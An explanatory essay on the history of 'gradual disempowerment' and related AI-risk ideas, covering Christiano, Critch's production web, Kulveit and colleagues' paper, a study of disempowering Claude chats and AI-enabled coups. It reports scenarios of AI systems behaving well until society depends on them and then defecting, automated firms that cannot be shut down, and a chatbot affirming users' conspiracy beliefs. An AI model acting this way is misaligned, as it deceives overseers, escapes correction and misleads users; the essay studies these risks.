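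In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah said that the word "structural" also suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. "Accident" seemed to him to leave more room for blame, as when people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. "Structural risk" was also never an exact name for a gradual loss of influence, because even a nuclear war that starts and ends in an afternoon can have structural causes.

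### The first half of "What failure looks like"

In March 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* on LessWrong. It describes two ways things could go wrong if nobody learns to make AI systems try to do what people want.

The first half is about measurement. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use the same method to help Bob find out whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because there is no quick result to measure. Christiano argued that machine learning would make people much better at the first task than the second. In his scenario, police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them and hiding their own failures. Companies would raise profits, eventually by manipulating customers and regulators. Advisers would convince investors that they had used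 their wealth to change the world, rather than helping them do so.

For a while people would notice these problems and choose better measures. As the system grew more complex, they would need AI to do that too, and it would have the same weakness. People might never all agree that something had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a time. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

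Christiano called this "going out with a whimper", echoing the line from Eliot that Bostrom had used for the slow catastrophe he described. Christiano said that none of the concerns in the post were new. In the second half, which ends with a "bang", AI systems that have learned to seek influence behave well until society depends on them too heavily to recover, and then stop cooperating.

### From many stakeholders to the production web

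In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) approached the subject as computer scientists, sorting research by how many people delegate tasks and how many AI systems carry them out. Most technical work on alignment concerned one person and one system, which they called "single/single" delegation. "Multi/multi" delegation involves many of each, and 4 of the report's 29 research directions fall under it. The report also lists the economic displacement of humans and "human enfeeblement" among the social conditions that could lead to extinction.

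Andrew Critch followed this in March 2021 with *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. "Multipolar" refers to a world with several AI-enabled powers instead of one. The main example is a story about a "production web".

1. Software companies sell AI assistants that help managers run their firms. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them.
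2. Firms that keep human managers fall behind, so their competitors' choices push them to automate as well. Some replace even the chief executive.
3. Automated firms make deals with one another faster than people can. Firms in mining, construction, energy and manufacturing come to form a web that needs nothing from companies outside it. They replace nearly all their workers, who receive generous retirement packages.
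4. The web sells people excellent goods at very low prices. Its firms find banks too slow and move to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve humanity or merely appease it. Lawsuits fail, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers, who have never had it so good.
6. People eventually agree that the firms' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then the firms' facilities are well defended and supply basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The firms gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that humans need and machines don't.

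Critch then varies the story. In one version, firms automate their engineers before their managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules boom, and stricter ones must relax their rules or lose importance. Governments could then stop the web only by fighting a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. All the versions end the same way, which Critch takes as evidence that the main cause is the competitive pressure to produce, not any particular firm's decision.

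Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who leads. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, explained that in such cases people's roles, such as producer and consumer, matter more than who fills them. Critch wanted researchers to make individual AI systems safer, but also to reduce the competitive pressure and find better ways for firms and countries to cooperate.

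The story depends on firms nearly always making the most efficient choice. A reviewer who greatly admired the post pointed out that this is often false, because large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may rebel against automation.

### Whether aligned AI would solve the problem

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, raised the more basic objection that the AI systems in the story were simply misaligned, because they didn't serve their owners. Christiano agreed. He asked why an AI chief executive that wanted to help its shareholders would let them suffocate, or why it wouldn't at least explain to the board where things were heading.

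He also doubted that firms would gain much by ignoring human needs. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99% of their income, while one who spends more on human welfare reinvests 95%. Christiano estimated that the second investor's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the reinvestment rate, the share would shrink to

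10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of its original size. The loss is then closer to a third, which makes his argument slightly stronger.

Carl Shulman applied the objection to governments. A few countries control most of the world's economic and military power, and they already regulate companies and go to war for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest and highly capable, leaders would learn that unrestricted competition was about to kill them and their families. Shulman expected them to make a deal, much as nuclear powers have avoided destroying one another. Kosoy added that people could ask their aligned AI systems to work out how to cooperate.

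Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that small flaws can compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. In his scenario, the AI chief executive does meet the board at first, but the board finds the meetings too slow and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that it will serve the board less well, but the board insists. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. Critch gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would relax their control over AI in this way until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

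Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the dispute was therefore about what to call the failure, but they also disagreed in practice about which research would help more. Christiano wanted research on making AI systems reliably pursue their users' interests, whereas Critch thought companies already had strong reasons to work on this and an additional researcher would do more good by studying cooperation.

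Another commenter tried to describe a disaster that didn't involve serious misalignment. In this scenario, two countries hand military decisions to AI systems that mean well but overestimate their bargaining skill. The systems threaten automatic retaliation, sincerely believing this is safe, and a war follows. Shulman found it hard to believe that leaders would irrevocably entrust nuclear weapons to systems so bad at predicting the result.

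The objection works best against the end of Critch's story, when a shortage of oxygen threatens everyone, including the people with the power to act. It is weaker against the middle, when people are losing influence but also getting richer. A board may learn from honest advice that everyone would be better off slowing down, but still prefer to compete if it expects its rivals to. The objection also assumes that people will have well-aligned AI in time. Shulman himself thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, between humans still developing the technology.

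Other researchers have kept the two problems separate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* considers developers who want to prevent costly conflict between their systems. A single joint system seems better for the world, but the developers have at least weak reasons to prefer building their own. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models mathematically how an AI can fail to act as its user prefers, or several AIs can fail to work well together. The informal argument has also continued, with one commenter in a discussion of *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* again arguing that everyone involved would have superhuman advice and would hear about a coming disaster.

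Christiano and Critch disagreed less than it seems from their argument. A week after Critch's production-web story appeared, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written some months earlier, and called Critch's post "similar in many ways".

### Widely read but rarely named

By the end of January 2025, when the new name appeared, more than 250 posts and comments on LessWrong, the EA Forum and related sites had linked to *What failure looks like*. About 120 had linked to Critch's post, published two years later. These figures count an article twice if its author posted it on two forums. They also aren't comparable with the 16 academic citations for "boring apocalypses", because forum users link far more freely than scholars cite.

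Both posts were also used in teaching. A training programme for new alignment researchers linked to both in its strategy curriculum, and Oregon State University's AI alignment reading group discussed Critch's. One LessWrong reviewer had made everyone they mentored study Critch's post. Another thought it was well written but a distraction, because in their view the biggest dangers came from AI systems with goals of their own.

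The names did much worse. None of the posts that linked to Critch's post by January 2025 has "RAAP", "agent-agnostic" or "production web" in its title. "RAAP" was also harder to use as a risk category because Critch stressed that some of these processes are good. He had predicted in 2021 that researchers worried about existential risk would probably neglect multi/multi delegation for at least another three to five years.

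The gap is widest for Christiano's post, which LessWrong's editors also curated. Its readers never settled on a name for the slow catastrophe in the first half. None of the posts linking to it has "whimper" in its title, and by January 2025 four had repeated the title "What failure looks like", which covers both halves. Counting links therefore overstates interest in the slow version. One reviewer singled out the sudden breakdown in the second half as the kind of scenario they were trying to prevent.

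Peer-reviewed research took up even less of this vocabulary. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety and sorted them into eight types of risk, from noisy data to a lack of monitoring, none of them structural or multipolar. They adapted their categories from a DeepMind scheme and left out forum posts, so the result partly reflects their method. Their search also ended in November 2023, shortly before Kasirzadeh proposed "accumulative" existential risk, in which small disruptions add up to a collapse.

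Kasirzadeh's term came closest to naming the shared idea, because it conveys both how the harm builds up and that the result can be existential. But a competing term, "gradual disempowerment", appeared only about a year later. By August 2025, two of the posts linking to Christiano's post had that phrase in their titles.

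## Gradual disempowerment since January 2025

In January 2025, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave this slow catastrophe its current name. The paper argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future even if no AI plots against people and AI never makes a sudden leap in ability. David Krueger, one of the six co-authors, had already written about the subject with Critch in the 2020 report on people delegating to AI.

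### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well on the whole. People steer these systems on purpose, for example by voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they have had to keep people fed, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is the main reason, and that people underrate it because nobody has seen a society without it.

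In the economy, people depend on each other as workers and as customers who spend their wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. If AI did most of the work, most households would no longer get money from wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to more complex ones. AI could take over the complex ones as well. A company that kept humans in charge would fall behind rivals that didn't, since software works around the clock, costs little to copy and isn't subject to a minimum wage. People who expected this would invest less in their training, which would speed up the change. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Good wages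 in the early years would therefore be weak evidence of what comes later.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator has to worry that the police will refuse an order or that crowds will protest. Political scientists have studied how this dependence weakens in "rentier states", which get most of their income from oil or similar sources. Their rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite and give everyone else less attention. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position, and automated police and soldiers would also remove the risk of mutiny.

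The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing to spread from mind to mind. A useful recipe spreads because it helps people, while an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. This limits how much harm an idea can do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to each other, an idea could thrive without keeping human followers alive.

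Their early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and both ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it shows that a pattern can spread partly because models easily reproduce it. It also spread because people found it fascinating, so it isn't yet an example of culture without humans.

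Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but no longer decide much, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs or keep basic freedoms.

| System | Whom it needs now | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers and consumers | People get richer, but nearly all economic activity serves AI operations | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
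| State | Taxpayers, soldiers and officials | Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to write and explain the laws | An automated state treats its citizens as a security risk |
| Culture | Creators and audiences | Human art flourishes on the margins of a machine-made culture | Networks of AI systems use people as a resource in battles over ideas |

### How the safeguards weaken each other

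Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income, an obvious remedy for mass unemployment, would only shift the problem. Citizens would depend for money on a government that no longer needed their taxes, and they would have to trust it to keep paying them when it had the least reason to.

Relying on one system to restrain another can also fail or backfire. A state could protect people from manipulative AI content, but it would then have more power over what voters see. Giving voters more direct power over the state would make it easier for a manipulative culture to capture the state through them. Companies can use money to corrupt the institutions meant to restrain them, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades shaping laws and public attitudes. Ordinary incentives, such as a company's wish to avoid regulation or a country's wish to keep up with its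 rivals, put pressure on each system, so the economy, culture and the state could all fail at about the same time.

Owning shares in AI companies might not be enough for people to keep their influence. The paper cites Beren Millidge, who compares such shareholders to the English landed aristocracy. The aristocrats were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began, but they still lost out to entrepreneurs.

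The argument's weakest step is from "institutions no longer need people" to "institutions no longer serve people". Pensioners do little paid work, yet many democracies treat them well because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still need workers and police officers, most of whom have parents and expect to grow old. Norway is a harder case for them. It has enormous oil revenues but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one long before it found oil. Dependence on citizens clearly helps make governments responsive, but good institutions may be able to survive without it, at least for some decades.

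For gradual disempowerment to end in catastrophe, AI has to displace most human work, institutions have to drift away from human interests as a result, other institutions have to fail to correct them, and the loss has to be permanent. If each step has an 80% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four is about 41%. At 50% per step, it is about 6%. Readers who find every step plausible can therefore still disagree widely about the overall risk, which Kulveit and colleagues call "substantial" without giving a number.

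### What the paper added to earlier work

The paper acknowledges the earlier work it draws on, quoting Bostrom's description of a "whimper" and Christiano's post on what failure looks like. It says that one class of risk in a 2023 taxonomy by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell "matches ours". It also quotes a 2024 post in which Critch, calling the process "industrial dehumanization", gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result.

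Christiano's earlier version of the argument focused on bad measurement, and Critch's on competition between companies. Kulveit and colleagues offer a more general explanation, declining dependence on people, and apply it to companies, governments and culture. They also explain how fixing a problem in one of these areas can cause harm in another.

This changes the old dispute over whether the AI systems in Critch's story were simply misaligned. In the new version, every AI system can do exactly what its operator asks, but the operator is a company or state whose own ties to human interests have weakened. Better alignment between an AI and its operator would not restore those ties.

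### From a preprint to a career profile

The paper first reached a large audience online. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a long LessWrong post about the paper, calls the process the baseline scenario if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first, and says humans would be unlikely to survive it for long. By April 4, 2025, about two months after the preprint, 80,000 Hours had published a profile of the problem, Cody Fenwick's *Gradual disempowerment* (2025). It summarises the paper's six claims and links to Christiano's post and Kasirzadeh's work on accumulative risk as further reading.

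Gradual disempowerment got an 80,000 Hours profile sooner than s-risks, which waited six years. This was partly a matter of timing, since 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on the transition to artificial general intelligence and was looking for neglected problems that AI might cause. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), published that June, put gradual disempowerment among its "emerging priorities", which the organisation considers more speculative but potentially critical. It put AI-enabled power grabs, a closely related worry about people deliberately seizing power, near the top of the main list. 80,000 Hours has since listed gradual disempowerment second of six emerging priorities, after the moral status of digital minds and just before s-risks. The gradual disempowerment profile is marked "exploratory", and the organisation writes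 that it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are.

ICML published a version of the paper in July 2025 under a new title, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. The preprint's title had begun with "gradual disempowerment" and left existential risk to the subtitle. The new title puts existential risk, the more established category, first, so readers who have never heard of gradual disempowerment can see why it might matter. It also asserts the paper's most disputed conclusion.

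The early preprint probably helped the idea gain traction. Under arXiv's later rule on position papers, the paper might have had to wait several months for peer review, and the career profile would have been very unlikely to appear in April.

A few months later, one of the six authors published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, which offers research ideas and suggests that a motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. On August 21, 2025, Robert Wiblin interviewed another author, David Duvenaud, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who had led a team at Anthropic, argued that even perfectly obedient AI could leave humans without control of the future.

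*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) addresses the part of the original theory about states. It describes governments that let AI systems allocate resources to whatever attracts attention, and officials who then cut out human deliberation because it looks like a wasteful delay. The paper calls this short-sightedness the primary mechanism of gradual disempowerment under advanced AI. This theory is much narrower than the original, in which a government could see the problem clearly and still feel unable to stop because its rivals wouldn't.

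AI companies have also begun to discuss the idea. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* warns that people can be heading toward disempowerment even if they still vote for their representatives. This closely matches the table's description of relative disempowerment in the state, though describing a danger doesn't commit a company to acting on it.

### Kulveit's account of the resistance

Jan Kulveit, who led the paper with Raymond Douglas, has described about a year and a half of conversations in which intelligent people who took other AI risks seriously avoided this one. He stresses that the account is subjective and that his co-authors haven't endorsed it, although they had sometimes noticed similar patterns.

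One pattern in how people responded to Kulveit is a "shell game", in which the hard part of the problem is always somewhere else. When he pointed out that automation could leave people without economic power, they said the state would redistribute wealth. When he explained why the state might stop serving its citizens, they trusted democratic culture to hold it in check, and when he said that culture could drift too, they looked to the economy or the state for help. Each answer was reasonable by itself. Specialists in one of these systems were especially likely to respond this way.

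Kulveit calls another pattern a "flinch", in which a researcher would follow the argument about jobs and then turn to a more familiar topic, such as whether machines would ever replace human massage therapists. Others thought the argument was one they already knew, about multipolar worlds or Christiano's influence-seeking AI. Alignment researchers often said that aligned AI would solve the problem later, or that humanity was doomed anyway.

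Kulveit suspects that incentives are part of the reason gradual disempowerment has not gained more traction. AI companies made their plans when the main worries were technical failure and the misuse of power, and they may have little influence over a slow change in the whole economy. Safety researchers have built careers on other accounts of AI risk. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten people in economics took the argument seriously. Proposals that span several disciplines are also hard to get funded.

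Kulveit's testimony is useful, but he wants the argument to succeed. A listener who changes the subject may be avoiding an uncomfortable thought, or may have found the argument's weak point. If machines couldn't replace humans in some large class of jobs, the rest of the argument would be much weaker, so a question about massage therapists isn't necessarily a distraction. Kulveit concedes at the end that he doesn't know what is going on.

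One reply supports part of the account. A technical alignment researcher wrote that they couldn't refute this kind of concern, but felt an impulse to dismiss it because they had many ideas for technical work and none for gradual disempowerment. They had not read the paper, though they had heard similar arguments. They also thought they were right to stay in technical research, where they believed things were going well.

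Despite this resistance, the idea spread quickly. It went from preprint to career profile in ten weeks, which few ideas in AI safety do. Perhaps people found it easier to adopt the name than to change their research plans.

### What the critics say

Several of the responses that frustrated Kulveit also appear in 80,000 Hours' profile, as reasons someone might reasonably give the problem less priority.

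If people avoid the other dangers of AI, they will have highly capable AI advisers to help them deal with gradual disempowerment. In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a commenter applied this argument to corrigible AI, which accepts correction and works as an extension of its user. The commenter compared using such a system to getting prosthetic legs, and handing decisions to an independent agent to letting someone carry you around. The commenter admitted that nobody yet has a technical plan for building corrigible AI, but thought research on it would address disempowerment fairly directly.

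Kulveit replies that it matters whom the AI serves. Companies and governments will probably build the most capable systems, and by then weaker AI will already have changed what those organisations want. An assistant loyal to a company doesn't give more power to that company's customers or former employees. This is a good answer for ordinary people, but it is less convincing for the people at the top, who would have loyal advisers and could keep their influence. In that case, a small group of humans holds power and everyone else has lost it, which is a different catastrophe from the one in the paper's title.

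Disempowerment might not be a catastrophe. The profile describes a society in which benevolent AI systems manage everything and humans flourish, and another in which humanity willingly leaves the future to AI systems it regards as worthy descendants. Kulveit and colleagues believe that losing the ability to direct resources towards human ends would be an enormous loss of potential even if nobody's quality of life fell. Readers who think humanity's potential consists of happy lives could disagree. Cremer and Kemp found the same ambiguity about what counts as humanity's potential in the definition of existential risk. It matters more here because relative disempowerment, as described, leaves people comfortable.

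The profile replies that people could lose control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse. They might be replaced by machines with no conscious experience, or by digital agents in ruthless competition. These outcomes would be bad on most views. But they would come later than the loss of influence itself, so someone who fears them has to argue that the comfortable stage wouldn't last. The paper's best argument for this is that people without power couldn't defend their share of land and energy if anyone else wanted it.

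Some people accept the danger but see no good way to reduce it. Kulveit and colleagues nearly agree, writing that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan. They suggest measuring AI's influence, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind the others. They also suggest giving people AI delegates that argue for their interests at machine speed. Their most ambitious proposal is research on "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a whole civilisation of people and machines tied to human values, but so far the term mainly names an unsolved problem.

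Even the more modest proposals are in dispute. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* questioned the plan to build AI that complements human workers instead of replacing them, since full automation would presumably still arrive soon afterwards and the work would at best delay it a little. A delay could still be valuable if people used it to strengthen their institutions, but then the institutions would solve the problem, rather than the complementary AI.

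Readers who said they had heard the argument before had a point, since much of the paper's own reading list makes similar arguments. An old argument can be correct, but it is also open to the old objections. Carl Shulman's reply to Critch, that well-advised leaders would make a deal first, still applies to the paper's most extreme outcomes, such as a world economy that stops producing what humans need to survive. It is a much weaker reason to think that leaders would protect everyone else's influence.

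### Who funds the work

MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, names the problem most directly. Its research stream led by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine looks for workable responses to gradual disempowerment. The two wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on how mass automation could remove people's economic power, and now work at the AI company Thinking Machines. They want fellows to find an indicator that would show whether workers are changing jobs or becoming permanently unnecessary, and they list Norway among the cases to explain. They are sceptical of a universal basic income for much the same reason as Kulveit and colleagues, and would prefer something a later government couldn't easily cancel, such as dividends tied to the location of data centres.

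Douglas and Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper that made the term "gradual disempowerment" known, run another stream at the same programme, called *Civilizational Alignment*. Its description doesn't use the term, so a search for it would find Drago and Laine's stream but miss this one. Douglas and Duvenaud propose studying how AI-era governments might tie political representation to particular minds, and how someone could cheat by creating huge numbers of new "persons".

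Elsewhere, gradual disempowerment appears as one item among many. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (zdgroff, July 2026) announced grants and fellowships from Longview Philanthropy for work on the possible moral status of AI systems. It lists "Risks of gradual disempowerment" last among eight topics on how society might respond. The organisers of the Sydney AI Safety Fellowship for early 2026 included it among the risks that concern them, but warned that mentors for some of these risks might be hard to find. 80,000 Hours names four organisations where people might do relevant research, including Forethought and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). These sources do not show how much funding goes to work on gradual disempowerment.

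The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, initially looks more promising. One of its special rounds for 2026 is on "Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment" and has a budget of $2–4 million. The organisers' stated motive is close to the paper's. They fear that AI could entirely replace the human species, and want people to keep pace with it economically.

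However, according to its announcement, the round funds technical research on enhancing human bodies and minds, especially intelligence, and philosophical work on how to use the results. The announcement doesn't mention gradual disempowerment. *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* (2026) lists the preferences of one of the round's grant recommenders, including brain interfaces, gene editing in the brain and reprogenetics (the use of genetic technology in human reproduction). Smarter humans might stay useful to institutions for longer, so the round could help with the problem. But none of the projects studies how governments or markets change when they stop needing people, and counting the $2–4 million as funding for work on gradual disempowerment would be misleading.

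The fund's main round has two further tracks with the same budget each. The "Freedom" track is about preventing concentrations of authority. The "Fairness" track covers how AI can "empower the disempowered", meaning people who might miss out on the benefits of AI while a privileged few gain. Both are closer to the paper's subject than brain implants are, although they mostly concern some humans having power over others.

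### Disempowerment in 1.5 million chats

The largest empirical study to use the word "disempowerment" is about individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain worked at Anthropic. Their two co-authors were Douglas and Duvenaud, who supervised the study.

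Sharma and colleagues call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot might wrongly tell them that the land is scrub, press them to care less about nature than they do, or write a public comment for them that misstates their position. A person could avoid all three problems and still have very little power, because the definition covers how well people act within their situation, not how many options they have.

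Transcripts seldom show what people truly value, so the study mainly measures the potential for disempowerment. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then rated each type of distortion in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Other steps grouped and summarised similar conversations so that no researcher had to read private chats.

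Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 cases of this type daily. Typically, a user described a conspiracy against them or a divine mission, and Claude enthusiastically agreed. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

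About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use. Some users had Claude write every message to a romantic interest and sent them unchanged.

The study also looked for signs of actual harm. It found signs of harm involving users' beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and involving their actions in 0.018%, such as when users regretted sending a message that didn't sound like them. It found none involving value judgements. These rates are probably underestimates, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

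The ratings are approximate. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The initial filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New Claude models came out around then, but the mix of users who leave ratings may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

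Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations that could disempower them. This could be a problem if developers train models on such ratings. To test this, Sharma and colleagues had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers. They then used a preference model, which predicts what people will like and guides training, to choose among the replies. The chosen replies were about as disempowering as the replies overall, so in this test the training signal neither reduced the problem nor made it much worse.

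#### Is this evidence for the original argument?

The study of chats by Sharma and colleagues provides only a little evidence about gradual disempowerment. "Gradual Disempowerment", the January 2025 paper, predicts that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need people, and no collection of chats can show that. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. A programmer who uses Claude sensibly every day and then loses their job to it would never appear in their figures. Software has one of the lowest rates in the study, although it is an obvious place to look for AI replacing human work. Conversely, a lonely person who lets a chatbot run their love life may still have a job and a vote.

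Sharma and colleagues suggest that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent AI. If such teams work faster but express their human members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it. The study doesn't test this, because it looks at single conversations and doesn't follow the results into workplaces.

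The study does support two smaller parts of the original argument. People sometimes hand over personal decisions willingly, without pressure from the AI, and they tend to like the experience at the time. Kulveit and colleagues had also asked for better monitoring of how AI systems influence their users, and the study is a serious attempt to provide it. Most of the other measures they proposed, such as AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and whether laws have become too complex for people to understand, concern institutions. Changes in those measures would be much more direct evidence about the thesis.

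#### Other things the word now measures

As with value lock-in, researchers have made the term easier to study by narrowing it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses a simulated grid world in which an AI assistant helps one person while a bystander shares the space. When the assistant could intervene directly and tried to infer and serve its user's goal, the bystander lost power in 96% of the generated settings. When it instead tried to maximise its user's options, the bystander lost power in 27%. In this study, one person loses influence because an AI helps another, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about humanity as a whole losing influence.

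*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) supplies a formula for a single person who takes advice from an AI:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone − what they can expect to achieve with the AI.

Both terms are measured against the person's original goals. If someone could have reached a result worth 60 by their own standards, and can expect only 45 after relying on the AI, their disempowerment is 15. A negative number would mean that the AI helped. The formula doesn't account for the AI changing what the person wants, which the paper leaves for future work. It would also be hard to apply to humanity as a whole, because nobody can say what the world economy would have achieved without AI or whose goals to use.

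Researchers who want to apply the original idea still lack a comparable measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) considers armed forces that gradually hand decisions to machines. Even for this one institution, it calls for a formal framework that defines gradual disempowerment, in the hope that researchers could then use data collected over time to detect the loss of human authority before the worst effects occur.

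## From stable totalitarianism to AI-enabled power grabs

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, but people might also use AI to take power on purpose. For years, writers on catastrophic risk discussed a version of this danger called "stable totalitarianism", though hardly anyone worked on it. In 2025, a reframed version rose almost to the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems.

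### Caplan's totalitarian dilemma

The economist Bryan Caplan previewed the idea in a 2005 Econlib blog post about a chapter he was writing on how a "stable totalitarian world order" might emerge. The chapter came out in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Caplan asked why the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao hadn't lasted longer. Military defeat ended Hitler's. Caplan rejected economic failure as the explanation for the other two, because Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. He thought the Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because new leaders no longer believed in them. Senior officials were the people most likely to see firsthand how much richer and happier people were abroad.

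A totalitarian state can cut itself off to keep its future leaders loyal, as North Korea has, but it then stops learning from other countries and may fall so far behind that they could remove its government at little risk to themselves. A totalitarian world government, like Bostrom's singleton, would not face this trade-off because it would have no rivals.

Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make much difference, because after Stalin's death the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He worried more about drugs that would let a dictator live forever, and about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose secret sceptics inside the party, who were the main threat to the regime.

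He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of countries never falls, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. If those were the only two possibilities, his 5% would imply about a 20% chance of a single world state, since 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 0.1% is roughly 5%.

AI comes up in a footnote, where Caplan responds to Bostrom's suggestion that a country with a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep such a breakthrough to themselves for long enough. Newer versions of the worry depend heavily on the possibility he dismissed.

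80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* brought Caplan's argument to people choosing careers, but rated the problem only "sometimes recommended". It also covered AI, citing Allan Dafoe's research agenda, which listed "robust totalitarianism" among four sources of catastrophic risk from AI. But 80,000 Hours wasn't sure what work on the AI version would look like, and knew of nobody working full-time on the problem. It thought the risk of perpetual totalitarianism was much lower than Caplan's 5%, although his estimate was for a regime that lasts 1,000 years.

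Caplan's remedies may partly explain why stable totalitarianism was neglected. He wanted to keep the world divided into many countries, teach people about the crimes of Lenin, Stalin and Mao, and let individuals use new biotechnology while watching governments closely. None of these proposals gave AI researchers anything to work on. He also warned that "overblown doomsday worries" could become the excuse for a world government, which probably made the topic less appealing to people who wanted countries to unite against extinction.

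### A coup with few human helpers

In 2025 Forethought published *AI-enabled coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden (who also co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*) and Rose Hadshar. Like the work on gradual disempowerment, it starts from the premise that rulers depend on soldiers and officials, who may refuse orders. If AI systems replaced them, a small group could take over without persuading anyone.

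*Extreme power concentration*, a career profile Hadshar later wrote for 80,000 Hours, gives examples of how many people big projects have needed. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Someone with enough AI workers could attempt projects on that scale while answering to almost nobody.

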